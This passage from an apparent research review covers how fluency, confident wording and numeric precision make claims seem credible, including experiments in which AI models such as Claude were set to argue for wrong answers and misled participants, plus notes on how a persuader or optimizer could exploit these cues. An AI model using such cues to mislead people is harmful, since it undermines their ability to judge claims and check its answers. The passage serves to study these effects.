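Newman and colleagues studied another way to make claims easier to process, by putting photographs beside them. The photographs gave no evidence about whether the claims were true. For example, a picture of macadamia nuts appeared with the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. In three experiments with about 200 people each, every participant judged some claims with a related photo, some with an unrelated photo (such as a bin) and some with no photo. People were slightly more likely to answer "true" with a related photo than with no photo (d between 0.13 and 0.20). Unrelated photos made no difference.

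The result changed with the mixture of claims that each person saw. In two further experiments, everyone saw some claims with photos and some without, but one group's photos were all related to the claims and the other group's were all unrelated. Related photos raised belief and unrelated photos lowered it. In the last two experiments, with 301 people each, every participant saw claims with only related photos, only unrelated photos or no photos. The effect of related photos disappeared, going from 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.25) in the previous pair of experiments to −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) on the study's measure of bias towards "true". The two intervals do not overlap, so small samples probably don't explain the difference.

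Newman and colleagues explain this by what readers expect. People don't register how easy a claim is in absolute terms. They register that it is easier or harder than they expected, and the surrounding claims set the expectation. If every claim comes with a helpful photo, none of them stands out. (Ease may not be the whole story, because photos also give people something to reason from. One participant, thinking aloud, accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".)

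The effect of repetition may also depend on people seeing repeated and new statements together. Newman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the effect disappeared when each person saw only repeated or only new statements. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.38 when people saw both kinds and 0.17 when they saw only one kind. But the second figure is based on only five effects, and its confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is consistent both with no effect and with one as large as when people saw both kinds.

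Chatbot prose tends to be equally easy to read from one sentence to the next. If the photo results carry over to wording, this ease should not make any particular claim in a conversation seem truer, because no claim beside it is harder to read. A persuader could create that contrast by stating its own claims simply and its opponents' claims in tangled sentences.

The expectation could also come from outside the conversation. The effect of "more" over "less" appears even when each person reads only one of the two forms, as in Skylark's first experiment. Perhaps people who read ten "less" sentences in a row find them awkward compared with how people normally talk. Similarly, a chatbot's answer might seem unusually clear compared with the emails and forum posts someone has read that day. That advantage would shrink as chatbots write more of what people read, and clumsy human writing might then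 be at a disadvantage instead.

Training a chatbot on raters' choices between answers might reward fluency that training on belief change would ignore. A rater who chooses between two answers sees both, which resembles the experiments in which photos had an effect. When each person instead reports their opinion before and after talking to one version of the chatbot, nobody sees the smoother and rougher versions together, which resembles the experiments in which photos had no effect. This prediction is based on experiments with trivia questions, and it assumes that the drafts differ enough in fluency to affect training.

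### Text passed between AIs

Polished machine text can seem more credible than the original even when readers see only one of the two. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to pass on the important parts to the next AI. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and this was repeated 100 times. A last copy rewrote the text for a human reader. For each type of text, about 200 people then read either the original or the final version.

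Two of the texts were about artificial sweeteners and weight, one written very tentatively and the other very assertively. Readers rated the final versions as more credible, by 0.64 points on a 7-point scale for the tentative text and 0.90 for the assertive one. They also found them more convincing and trusted them more. Their willingness to use sweeteners stayed the same for the assertive text and fell by 0.40 points for the tentative one, a drop just short of statistical significance. They were more willing to share the final versions, by 1.01 points for the tentative text and 0.54 for the assertive one.

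These gains are larger than most of the fluency effects above would suggest, and fluency is probably not their main cause. The original texts were deliberately extreme in their level of certainty (the assertive one used phrases like "mathematical fact"), and the chain moved both towards a moderate level. A reader could reasonably trust the final version more because it had dropped such language. The chain also removes content. In a separate test, it cut a 195-word news article about library renovations to about 50 words, and readers of the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original.

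For the other texts, there is little sign that the rewriting changed opinions. Support for the library project and for letting a controversial speaker appear at a university did not differ significantly between the two groups of readers. However, readers of the rewritten text about the speaker felt less sure of their position and thought the text much less fair to both sides. Ghafouri and Ferrara report credibility ratings only for the sweetener texts, where the gain in credibility came with a gain in sharing but not in sweetener use. A system optimized for shares would therefore have learned to write like the text at the end of the chain, but optimizing for sweetener use would not have favored that style.

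## Confident tone: when does sounding sure persuade?

A more confident tone does not always make a text more credible. Readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment trusted the assertive text about sweeteners more after a chain of AIs had toned it down. Most research on advice, however, suggests that people find confident advisers more credible. In Price and Stone's (2004) study of the confidence heuristic, for example, people chose between financial advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, and preferred the overconfident one.

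Following the surer speaker makes sense if speakers sound surer when they are more likely to be right. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, sounding sure on 42 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Then 42 of the 51 confident answers are right (82%), and 28 of the 49 hesitant ones (57%). A listener who gives more weight to the confident answers will do better than one who ignores tone. Now suppose an editor rewrites all 100 answers to sound sure. Only 70% of the confident answers are now right, so a listener who has learned to expect 82% will trust them too much.

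### Confidence that comes from knowledge

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic where it should work best, with pairs of people who wanted the same thing but knew different amounts. In three experiments, the partners looked at the same options, discussed them and then answered separately. One had strong evidence, the other had weak evidence, and neither could see the other's. In the first two experiments, each earned 40p if they agreed on the right answer, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed. These payments make it worth deferring to a better-informed partner. With two options and a partner who is right 90% of the time, someone with no idea earns 38p on average by copying the partner and 19p by guessing.

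| Experiment | Participants | Task | Strong evidence prevailed | Weak evidence prevailed | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Match a police composite picture to one of nine faces | 61% | 32% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 82 | Choose which of two shapes is closer in size to a third | 86% | 8% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 78 | The same shapes, face to face or by instant message | 85% | 10% | 0.88 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in an outcome associated with one factor, after excluding variation due to other factors. In the second experiment, the difference is d = 3.95, which is extremely large for psychology. People with strong evidence also reported more confidence in that experiment, 84 out of 100 compared with 68.

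Instant messaging worked as well as talking face to face, so people can convey that they know something without a firm voice or a steady look. One way may be to answer first. In the third experiment, the partner with strong evidence was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials, and people who did this more often also prevailed more often (r of about 0.4). Many of these discussions contained little more than an answer, such as one in which a pair settled a question with "A?", "A" and "Yeah".

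The effect was weakest with the faces. Pulford and colleagues suggest that faces gave people more to talk about, such as ears and hairstyles, so they relied less on how sure the other person sounded. The task was also hard enough that people with strong evidence sometimes picked the wrong face. When the likely gap in confidence between the partners was less than about 25 points, the better-informed partner was noticeably less persuasive. The heuristic seems to matter most when people can't easily put their reasons into words, which is rarely the case in an argument about policy.

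These experiments varied people's evidence, and their tone could change with it. Someone whose evidence does not favour either shape has no reason to resist a partner's suggestion, however the partner words it. The very large effect sizes therefore show how much influence the better-informed person has in a cooperative conversation, but provide little evidence about the effect of adding "definitely" to a message.

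### Confidence that turns out to be misplaced

In studies by Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008), participants read hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than that of a less confident witness. This result led the researchers to propose the calibration hypothesis, that people assume a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy until they can check.

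Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, compared this hypothesis with the confidence heuristic. They showed 184 people head-and-shoulders photographs and asked them to guess the weight of the person in each one. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then named a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

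Confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible. On a 5-point scale, accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were not. Sah and colleagues also measured influence, which they defined as the distance participants moved toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between their first guess and the advice. If someone guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and changes to 165, the score is 0.75. Accurate advisers had much more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), but confidence made no significant difference to influence.

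A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether they could check. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and some could pay to find out. With free feedback, confidence again had no significant effect on influence. With no feedback, participants moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's, a difference of roughly d = 0.5. They also rated the confident adviser as more credible, by 3.54 to 3.20. In this group, the adviser's accuracy made no difference to either measure. (People usually move only about 30% of the way towards numerical advice. These participants probably moved further because they thought the adviser had seen better photographs.)

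When participants had to pay for feedback, confident advisers still had more influence than unconfident ones (77% against 54%). Checking one photograph cost participants a lottery ticket, half the most they could earn on it. Even so, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser paid at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among people who never paid, the confident adviser had about twice as much influence as the unconfident one (0.83 against 0.42), while among those who paid, confidence made no difference to influence. People chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But advisers were assigned at random, so the adviser's confidence did cause people to check less.

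These results fit the view that cues act as signals. They also show how a confident tone could stay persuasive for longer than that view suggests, because it discourages people from checking whether the confidence is justified.

Advisers can express some kinds of uncertainty without losing credibility. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range of outcomes or a probability. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain admits that the weather is uncertain but can still sound knowledgeable, whereas one who says "I'm not sure, but it might rain" casts doubt on their own competence.

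### Changing only the wording of an AI's answer

An adviser who claims 95% confidence gives a specific probability of being right, which a listener has some reason to consider. Words such as "clearly" are vaguer. Two experiments from 2025 varied only how sure an AI's answers sounded and kept their content the same.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 American adults to judge 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's answer. The answers contained either little or much detail. The researchers had a language model rewrite neutral answers to add either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or assertions such as "undoubtedly".

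Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief shift, the number of points someone moves towards the AI's position, from a belief switch, which means crossing the midpoint. If the AI supports a claim, someone who goes from 20 to 40 has shifted 20 points without switching, while someone who goes from 45 to 55 has shifted 10 points and switched. Detailed answers in a neutral tone produced the largest changes overall, although the researchers had predicted that surer answers would change beliefs more. Highly confident answers also shifted beliefs towards the AI, but were less effective at getting people to switch sides. The experiment does not show why, though people who disagree may resist an answer that leaves no room for doubt.

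In 19% of all cases, people moved away from the AI's position, and this happened more often when the AI expressed low confidence. Many of these people had misread which side the AI was on. The figure falls to 12% if we count only moves away from the side people thought the AI was on. An answer containing "I cannot provide a definitive answer" is less clear as well as less confident, so some of the apparent benefit of confidence may come from clarity.

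In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone affects how critically people read. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short story, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step explanation. The researchers planted an error in most of the explanations, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They then randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by swapping a few words, such as "might", "likely" and "definitely".

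| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 41% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people significantly less likely to report an error in the reasoning, but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. People already had their own moral views on these stories, and a confident tone did not change them. The drop in error reports resembles the finding that people paid less often to check a confident adviser. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people were more likely to verify an answer themselves if the AI said it was unsure.

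The drop in reported errors may overstate how many real errors people missed. The three percentages average 46%, close to the average for all explanations, including those without errors. The average for flawed explanations alone was about 58%. The figures in the table therefore seem to include false alarms, which a confident tone may also have reduced. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, the hardest errors to notice.

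If a confident tone mainly makes people scrutinize a message less, it should help weak arguments more than strong ones, because scrutiny does more harm to weak ones. A persuader with good evidence would gain little from sounding confident. Studies that measure only agreement could easily miss this effect, particularly if they use messages without flaws.

An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made decisions with an AI's advice rated their confidence in those decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a 7-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. However, if the AI was more certain on easier questions, some of that difference would come from the questions rather than from how the AI expressed itself.

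Many models already sound fairly sure, which limits what an optimizer could gain by making them sound surer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training on human ratings biases models towards confidence. Wu and colleagues noticed that their model's answers contained no words such as "might" or "possibly" unless they asked for them. In their experiment, adding assertions to a neutral answer did not make it more persuasive overall. In other settings, an optimizer would have hedges to remove. Park and colleagues found hedges in 24% to 48% of the explanations six models wrote, depending on the model and the prompt.

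### Claude against paid human persuaders

The best-known evidence that confident wording makes AI persuasive comes from a quiz experiment. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 888 people to take the quiz and 354 to act as persuaders, 1,242 in total. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were arguing for. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

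Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). People accepted most of the right answers anyway, which left less room for a lead. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 82% when Claude argued for the correct answers and 55% when it argued against them.

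Claude's lead started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Human persuaders showed no decline. Liu and colleagues also found that after quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This suggests that people came to distrust Claude when it contradicted something they knew. An AI judge also counted many more repeated rhetorical patterns in Claude's messages than in those of the human persuaders, so people may have tired of Claude's style as well.

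To find out what made Claude persuasive, the researchers counted words in the chats. Claude used more maximizers ("completely", "totally") than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers who read more of them complied more often. Multiplying the two relationships gives an estimate that maximizers account for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.8), or a fifth of the total.

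Claude used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, as a more confident speaker would, but it also used fewer boosters. Neither hedges nor boosters predicted whether people complied. Length could matter more than any of these words. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for a human persuader. In the model that included all the measures, length accounted for 4.8 points of Claude's lead and maximizers for 1.4, although the estimate for length was too imprecise to rule out zero. Longer messages can also contain more facts and arguments.

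People were randomly assigned to chat with Claude, so the experiment shows that Claude caused more compliance and more maximizers. But the number of maximizers each person read was not randomly assigned, so this kind of analysis, called mediation analysis, can show only a correlation between maximizers and compliance. Compliance could also lead to maximizers, since a persuader may write "you're totally right" because the other person has just agreed.

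Maximizers can appear to increase compliance even when they have no effect. Suppose half of all quiz takers are agreeable and comply 80% of the time, while the rest are stubborn and comply 50% of the time, whatever words the persuader uses. Persuaders use maximizers in 40% of their chats with agreeable people and 10% of their chats with stubborn ones. Out of 200 chats, 50 contain maximizers, and 37 of those (74%) end in compliance. Of the other 150, 93 (62%) do. The 12-point gap arises only because persuaders use maximizers more often with agreeable people.

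The researchers warn that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of Claude's writing. Their follow-up study with another model, DeepSeek v3, gives another reason to doubt that maximizers themselves persuade. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, and the analysis again linked them to compliance, but its overall compliance rate did not differ significantly from that of the human persuaders. In a later comparison with expert persuaders, words of conviction did not explain the AI's lead. A direct test would have the same model argue the same case with and without maximizers.

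### Assistants that are wrong every time

The quiz suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI persuader, but it doesn't show what they need to learn this. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly varied how often an AI argued for the right answer. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the AI's answer.

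In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, the AI used the last question to argue against the correct answer that the participant had been surest of. The table shows how often the AI won the last argument.

| Participant's initial answer | Feedback after each conversation | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
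|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much less on an AI that had misled them four times. Without this feedback, the AI's record had no significant effect, and an AI that had been wrong every time still talked nearly half of the participants out of a correct answer they had been sure of. Trust started high, and participants who received feedback mostly lost trust in bad assistants and gained little in good ones.

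This matches what Sah and colleagues found with human advisers, but it seems to conflict with the quiz, where people grew warier of Claude as it went on. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues ensured that each participant had been wrong about half of the questions in the first four conversations, and had the AI disagree with them half the time, so participants could not infer from a disagreement that the AI was wrong. In the quiz, people working alone got 70% of the answers right, so participants' own knowledge gave them a better chance of catching a false claim.

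Even participants who noticed the errors were poor at identifying the cause. In the first experiment, they rated the consistently wrong AI as about equally likely to have made mistakes or to have been told to mislead them. The researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

A fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI more. On the last question, the AI won 90% of arguments if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or that human advisers sometimes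 explained even correct answers badly.

The study did not vary the AI's tone, but in the third experiment some participants had no conversation and saw only an unhedged message such as "The correct answer is", followed by the answer. This message changed people's minds on the last question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation. In conversation, the AI could give reasons and respond to objections, which gave people much more reason to abandon an answer they were sure of, though when it argued for a wrong answer it nearly always made false statements.

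## Precise numbers: when are they believed more than round ones?

A writer can sound sure without using confident words, by giving a precise number. If the bicycle leaflet gives the share of stolen bikes that get back to their owners as 32.7% instead of "about a third", readers may make an estimate closer to the leaflet's figure, think the writer better informed, or become more willing to register their own bikes. These are separate effects, and most of the evidence concerns the first, usually in estimates of prices. Some experiments find that people who give precise numbers seem to know more, but there is little evidence that precision makes people accept a conclusion.

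### Two explanations

Research on precision grew out of work on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near a number they have just seen, called the anchor. In *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), Janiszewski and Uy proposed that people adjust in smaller steps from a precise anchor than from a round one. Suppose a customer estimates what a shop paid for an item by taking ten steps down from its price. Steps of a dollar from $30 lead to an estimate of $20, while steps of 25 cents from $29.75 lead to $27.25.

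The other explanation is that people draw conclusions about whoever chose the number. Mason, Lee and colleagues argue in *Precise offers are potent anchors* that a negotiator who names a precise price seems to have researched it, so the other side takes it more seriously. Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014) found that people also seem more confident when they give precise numbers. Some people choose which number to publish with this in mind. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet reported 29,002 so that nobody would suspect it of rounding.

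The explanations differ in what they predict when people have more reason to adjust. On a finer scale, every extra step widens the gap between the round and the precise number. Four steps take the customer down by $4 from the round price and $1 from the precise one, a gap of $3, while ten steps make the gap $7.50. An inference about the speaker implies no such pattern. There are other differences too:

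| Situation | Finer mental scale | Inference about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program supplies the number | Precision still matters | Precision stops mattering |
| The extra digits are irrelevant to the question | Precision still matters | Precision stops mattering |
| People have more reason to adjust | The effect grows | No clear prediction |
| An expert hears a price given to the cent | The effect is at its strongest | The speaker may look incompetent |

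Zhang and Schwarz point out that both explanations could be partly right, since people may not bother to form a finer scale unless the digits seem informative.

### A price from a shop or from a program

Zhang and Schwarz tested the inference by changing where the number came from. In their shop experiment, 112 people guessed what retailers pay for a DVD drive. Half read that a major retailer charged $29.75 or $30 for it. The others picked three stores from a list of five, waited while a program appeared to fetch the prices, and then saw the average.

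| Source of the price | Average guess below $30 | Average guess below $29.75 | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.2 | $4.7 | 0.82 |
| Computer program | $7.6 | $8.1 | 0.1 |

The small difference in the program's row could easily be chance. With only about 28 people in each of the four groups, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.4 for the retailer's effect and from about −0.6 to 0.4 for the program's, so the study could have missed a moderate precision effect for the program. The difference between the two sources was significant, but not by much (p just under 0.04).

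The sources differed not only in whether they had intentions but also in where their numbers came from. Someone at the retailer had set the price, whereas the program reported an average of three prices. Averages usually aren't round, so $29.75 gave no clue to how carefully any store had worked out its price. A person reporting the same average might have had no more influence than the program did.

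In their other experiments, Zhang and Schwarz kept the source the same and varied whether the extra digit was relevant. They told 104 people, mostly students, that the basketball player ranked fifth on a list made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. After nine people were excluded, guesses for the player ranked eighth averaged 47.3% with the precise figure and 41.0% with the round one. For the player ranked 108th, precision made no significant difference. Another experiment, with 70 students, showed that the fifth player's record still affected guesses for the 108th, which averaged 42% without it and about 33% with either version. The extra digit seems to matter only when the comparison is close, which fits the inference explanation better than the finer-scale one.

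A chatbot differs from both the retailer and the price-fetching program because it writes sentences and could have written "about a third" instead of "32.7%". Users who treat it as a speaker would probably take the decimal as a sign that the chatbot has a source, while those who treat it as a calculator would probably ignore the decimal, as participants apparently did with the program. They might also assume that a machine is good with numbers and trust its digits without considering its intentions. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people can suspect a purpose behind a chatbot's answers, but they don't show how people interpret its decimals.

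Adding a chatbot as a source in Zhang and Schwarz's design would directly test whether the effect of precision differs between human and chatbot sources. If precision had an effect of d = 0.4 with a human source and none with a chatbot, the experiment would need nearly 200 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be about seven times the original sample.

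### Does the effect replicate?

Janiszewski and Uy's experiments were small as well. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018), a blog post about an attempt to replicate one of them, gives sample sizes of 43, 85, 45, 59 and 149. Later work seemed to confirm the result, and by March 2016 all 49 published studies of the question had found that people stayed closer to more precise numbers. Such a consistent record is unlikely even if the effect is real. If each study had a 90% chance of detecting it, all 49 would succeed only about once in 170 tries. Some unsuccessful studies probably went unpublished, in which case the published effects are too large on average.

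The replication attempt was part of a large project that repeated about a hundred psychology experiments. It repeated the experiment with 59 participants, which had varied how precise the number was and how much reason people had to adjust from it. In the original, the difference in adjustment between precise and round numbers roughly doubled when people had more reason to adjust, as the finer-scale account predicts. In the replication, which had about twice as many participants, people again adjusted less from precise numbers, but the difference did not grow when they had more reason to adjust.

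FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online record of replications, counts this replication as a success because the basic effect appeared again. Replication Index calls that a classification mistake, since the growing gap was the original experiment's key result. The replication supports the claim that precision affects estimates, but not Janiszewski and Uy's explanation for it.

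The effect was also much smaller in the replication. Its test statistics imply a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations between precise and round numbers, compared with more than two in the original. An effect of 0.46 is still sizeable, and it is a safer estimate than the original figure or the 0.82 for Zhang and Schwarz's retailer.

The effect of precision may be even smaller for numbers in general. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied many features of the anchor. Precision had a small effect or none, while more extreme anchors had more influence and less informative ones had less. The numbers came from the experimenters, not from a seller or adviser, so the result for precision is compatible with the inference account. It counts against the finer-scale account, which implies that precision should matter whoever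 gives the number.

Anchoring itself is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, estimates that people's answers after high and low anchors differ by 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after correction for publication bias. So the size of a number probably changes someone's estimate more than its decimals do. But changing the size also changes the claim, whereas "32.7%" and "about a third" can both be true.

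Janiszewski and Uy also analysed 12,581 home sales. After adjusting for the asking price itself, they found that homes with precise asking prices tended to sell for more. With so many sales, the result was clearly statistically significant, but it implies a correlation of only about 0.04. Sellers chose their own asking prices, so those who chose precise ones may have differed in other ways, such as how well they knew the market.

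### Bargaining with precise prices

Mason and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that precision makes a speaker seem informed. They asked 238 people to imagine selling a used car to a young man who offered $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135. When his offer was precise, participants thought he had researched the car's value more thoroughly and made counteroffers closer to it. How informed he seemed statistically accounted for part of the link between precision and smaller counteroffers, but this analysis cannot show that seeming informed caused them.

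Their experiment with live negotiations shows why movement from an anchor is a poor measure of success. In 74 pairs, the buyer of a car made the opening offer, and the researchers told about half of these buyers to name a precise figure. The sellers' counteroffers were $3,197 above a precise offer on average and $4,235 above a round one. The final price was also closer to the opening offer when that offer was precise. However, buyers who named a precise figure had opened about $600 higher. They ended up paying $12,932 on average, compared with $13,022 for the others, and a difference of $90 could easily be chance. (The higher opening offers may themselves have been chance, but they leave little evidence that precision saved anyone money.)

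Precision works in bargaining even though people know that negotiators are self-interested. This is surprising because, in earlier research that Zhang and Schwarz cite, precise expressions lost their influence when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent. Mason and colleagues suggest that a self-interested opponent can still be well informed. Thorsteinson (2021) found that precise offers drew smaller counteroffers in three studies, even from people who knew that negotiators use precision as a tactic. This result is hard to square with the view that cues are signals, because on that view suspicion should weaken them. But people who know that some sellers use the tactic may not suspect the seller they are dealing with.

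Experience seems to matter more than a warning. Five experiments with 1,320 people tested how professional negotiators respond to precise prices. In one, car mechanics and car salespeople read an owner's offer to sell a year-old Peugeot and stated the most they would pay. The two groups had worked with cars for about the same length of time, but the salespeople negotiated far more sales.

| Owner's asking price | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
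|---|---|---|
| Round (€28,000) | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| Moderately precise (€27,830 or €28,170) | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| To the cent (€27,837.63 or €28,162.37) | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| To the cent, with an explanation | €24,222 | €23,350 |

Mechanics would pay more as the price became more precise. Salespeople would pay more for a moderately precise price, but about €3,000 less if it went down to the cent. They also thought the owner was less competent when the price was that precise. Real-estate agents responded in the same way to a chemical plant priced in whole euros, so the cents are not the whole explanation. They offered more when the price was €25,750,000 than when it was €26,000,000 or €25,748,637. A finer mental scale can't easily explain a reversal that appears only among experts.

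In the last row of the table, the owner explained the price as an expert's valuation adjusted for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. This explanation restored the very precise price's influence on salespeople, perhaps because it made the owner seem competent. But it also gave them some reasons to think the car was worth more, so it was not purely a cue. A further experiment, in which recruiters considered a candidate's salary request, paired an explanation with round requests too. The explanation helped the most precise requests more than round ones, as expected, but the test for this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance.

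These results suggest that decimals should work best on readers who don't know how people usually measure the quantity. A police analyst may know that nobody can track stolen bikes well enough to justify "32.7%", and think less of the leaflet for using it.

In six studies with 1,580 people, participants were less likely to start negotiating with someone who had named a precise price, partly because that person seemed inflexible. Experiments that begin with both sides already negotiating cannot detect this effect. In persuasion, the equivalent would be a reader who stops reading because the precise figure suggests that the writer will not listen.

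### Political figures and health risks

Precision has added much less credibility to political numbers. In January 2014, 1,505 Danes took part in three experiments on forecasts and policy goals. In one, 749 of them chose which of two economic forecasts they trusted more. They split about evenly when the choice was between growth of 1.5% and 1.463%, but 76% chose 1.5% when the alternative was 1.537%. If people had simply preferred precise numbers, or round ones, they would have favoured the same kind both times. They mostly trusted the gloomier forecast, which may have reflected their opinion of the government.

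The other 756 people saw only round or only precise figures and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 10. For a budget cut and a fall in unemployment, precision made almost no difference to their confidence, and the sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about half a point. For economic growth, people had slightly more confidence in the round figure (5.2 against 4.8).

In the third experiment, all 1,505 participants rated how likely the country was to achieve three goals, such as a 30% share of renewable energy by 2020. Half had read that political consultants who know how to convince voters help set such goals, and the other half had read that scientific experts do. Precise numbers made the public spending goal seem slightly more achievable and had no significant effect on the other two. The effect of precision did not depend on which source people had read about. That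 counts against the idea that precision works through what people infer about the speaker, although the description of the source made little difference to the ratings overall, so people may have ignored it.

These results are more relevant to the leaflet than haggling over a car is, because they measure how much people trust a figure in a public claim. Precise figures had no consistent advantage over round ones.

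Round numbers may even be better at getting people to act. Wadhwa and Zhang, in *When Numbers Make You Feel*, report six experiments in which people were more inclined to protect their health after reading round figures than after reading precise ones. Their explanation is that round numbers are easier to process, which makes a frightening risk feel more frightening. Four of the experiments compared what people said or did after the two kinds of message:

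| Message | Outcome | Round | Precise | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine cuts the risk of bird flu by 60.00% or 60.41% | Intention to take it (1–9) | 4.92 | 3.80 | 0.45 |
| Obesity causes 15.00% or 15.29% of deaths | Unhealthy foods eaten in the next day | 1.90 | 2.65 | 0.47 |
| Flu affected 20.00% or 20.37% of Americans last year | Change in glasses of water drunk | +0.55 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
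| Gum disease affects 60.00% or 60.41% of people | Seconds spent flossing | 58 | 47 | about 0.3 |

Round numbers affected behaviour without matching effects on belief, so a persuader who measured only beliefs would have missed their advantage. People who read "60.00%" were readier to take the vaccine but didn't rate it as significantly more effective, and those who flossed for longer didn't think flossing was more important. Wadhwa and Zhang expected this because, on their account, the numbers change how people feel about a risk, not what they think of the remedy.

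These results call for caution. The samples ranged from 100 to about 190 people, and several results were only just significant. In the food and water experiments, the groups reported different behaviour the next day, but their intentions had not differed when they read the message. If a more frightening message caused the change, one would expect their intentions to differ too. Wadhwa and Zhang suggest that direct instructions such as "Drink More Water!" may have hidden the difference. The round figures were also written in an unusual way. Few leaflets say "60.00%", and the two zeros suggest a precise measurement that happened to come out round. Participants in a separate check did rate "60.00%" as less precise than "60.41%", but the experiments do not show how people would respond to a plain "60%".

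The way shop prices are written also affects some outcomes more than others. *A meta-analysis on the effects of just-below versus round prices* (Troll, 2023) pooled 69 studies that compared prices like $29.99 with prices like $30. These comparisons don't test precision alone, since a just-below price also changes the first digit. People were more likely to underestimate just-below prices (g = 0.67), but they bought only slightly more at those prices (g = 0.13) and judged the product's quality no differently (g = 0.00). Correcting for publication bias makes the effects smaller.

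### Round numbers are easier to use

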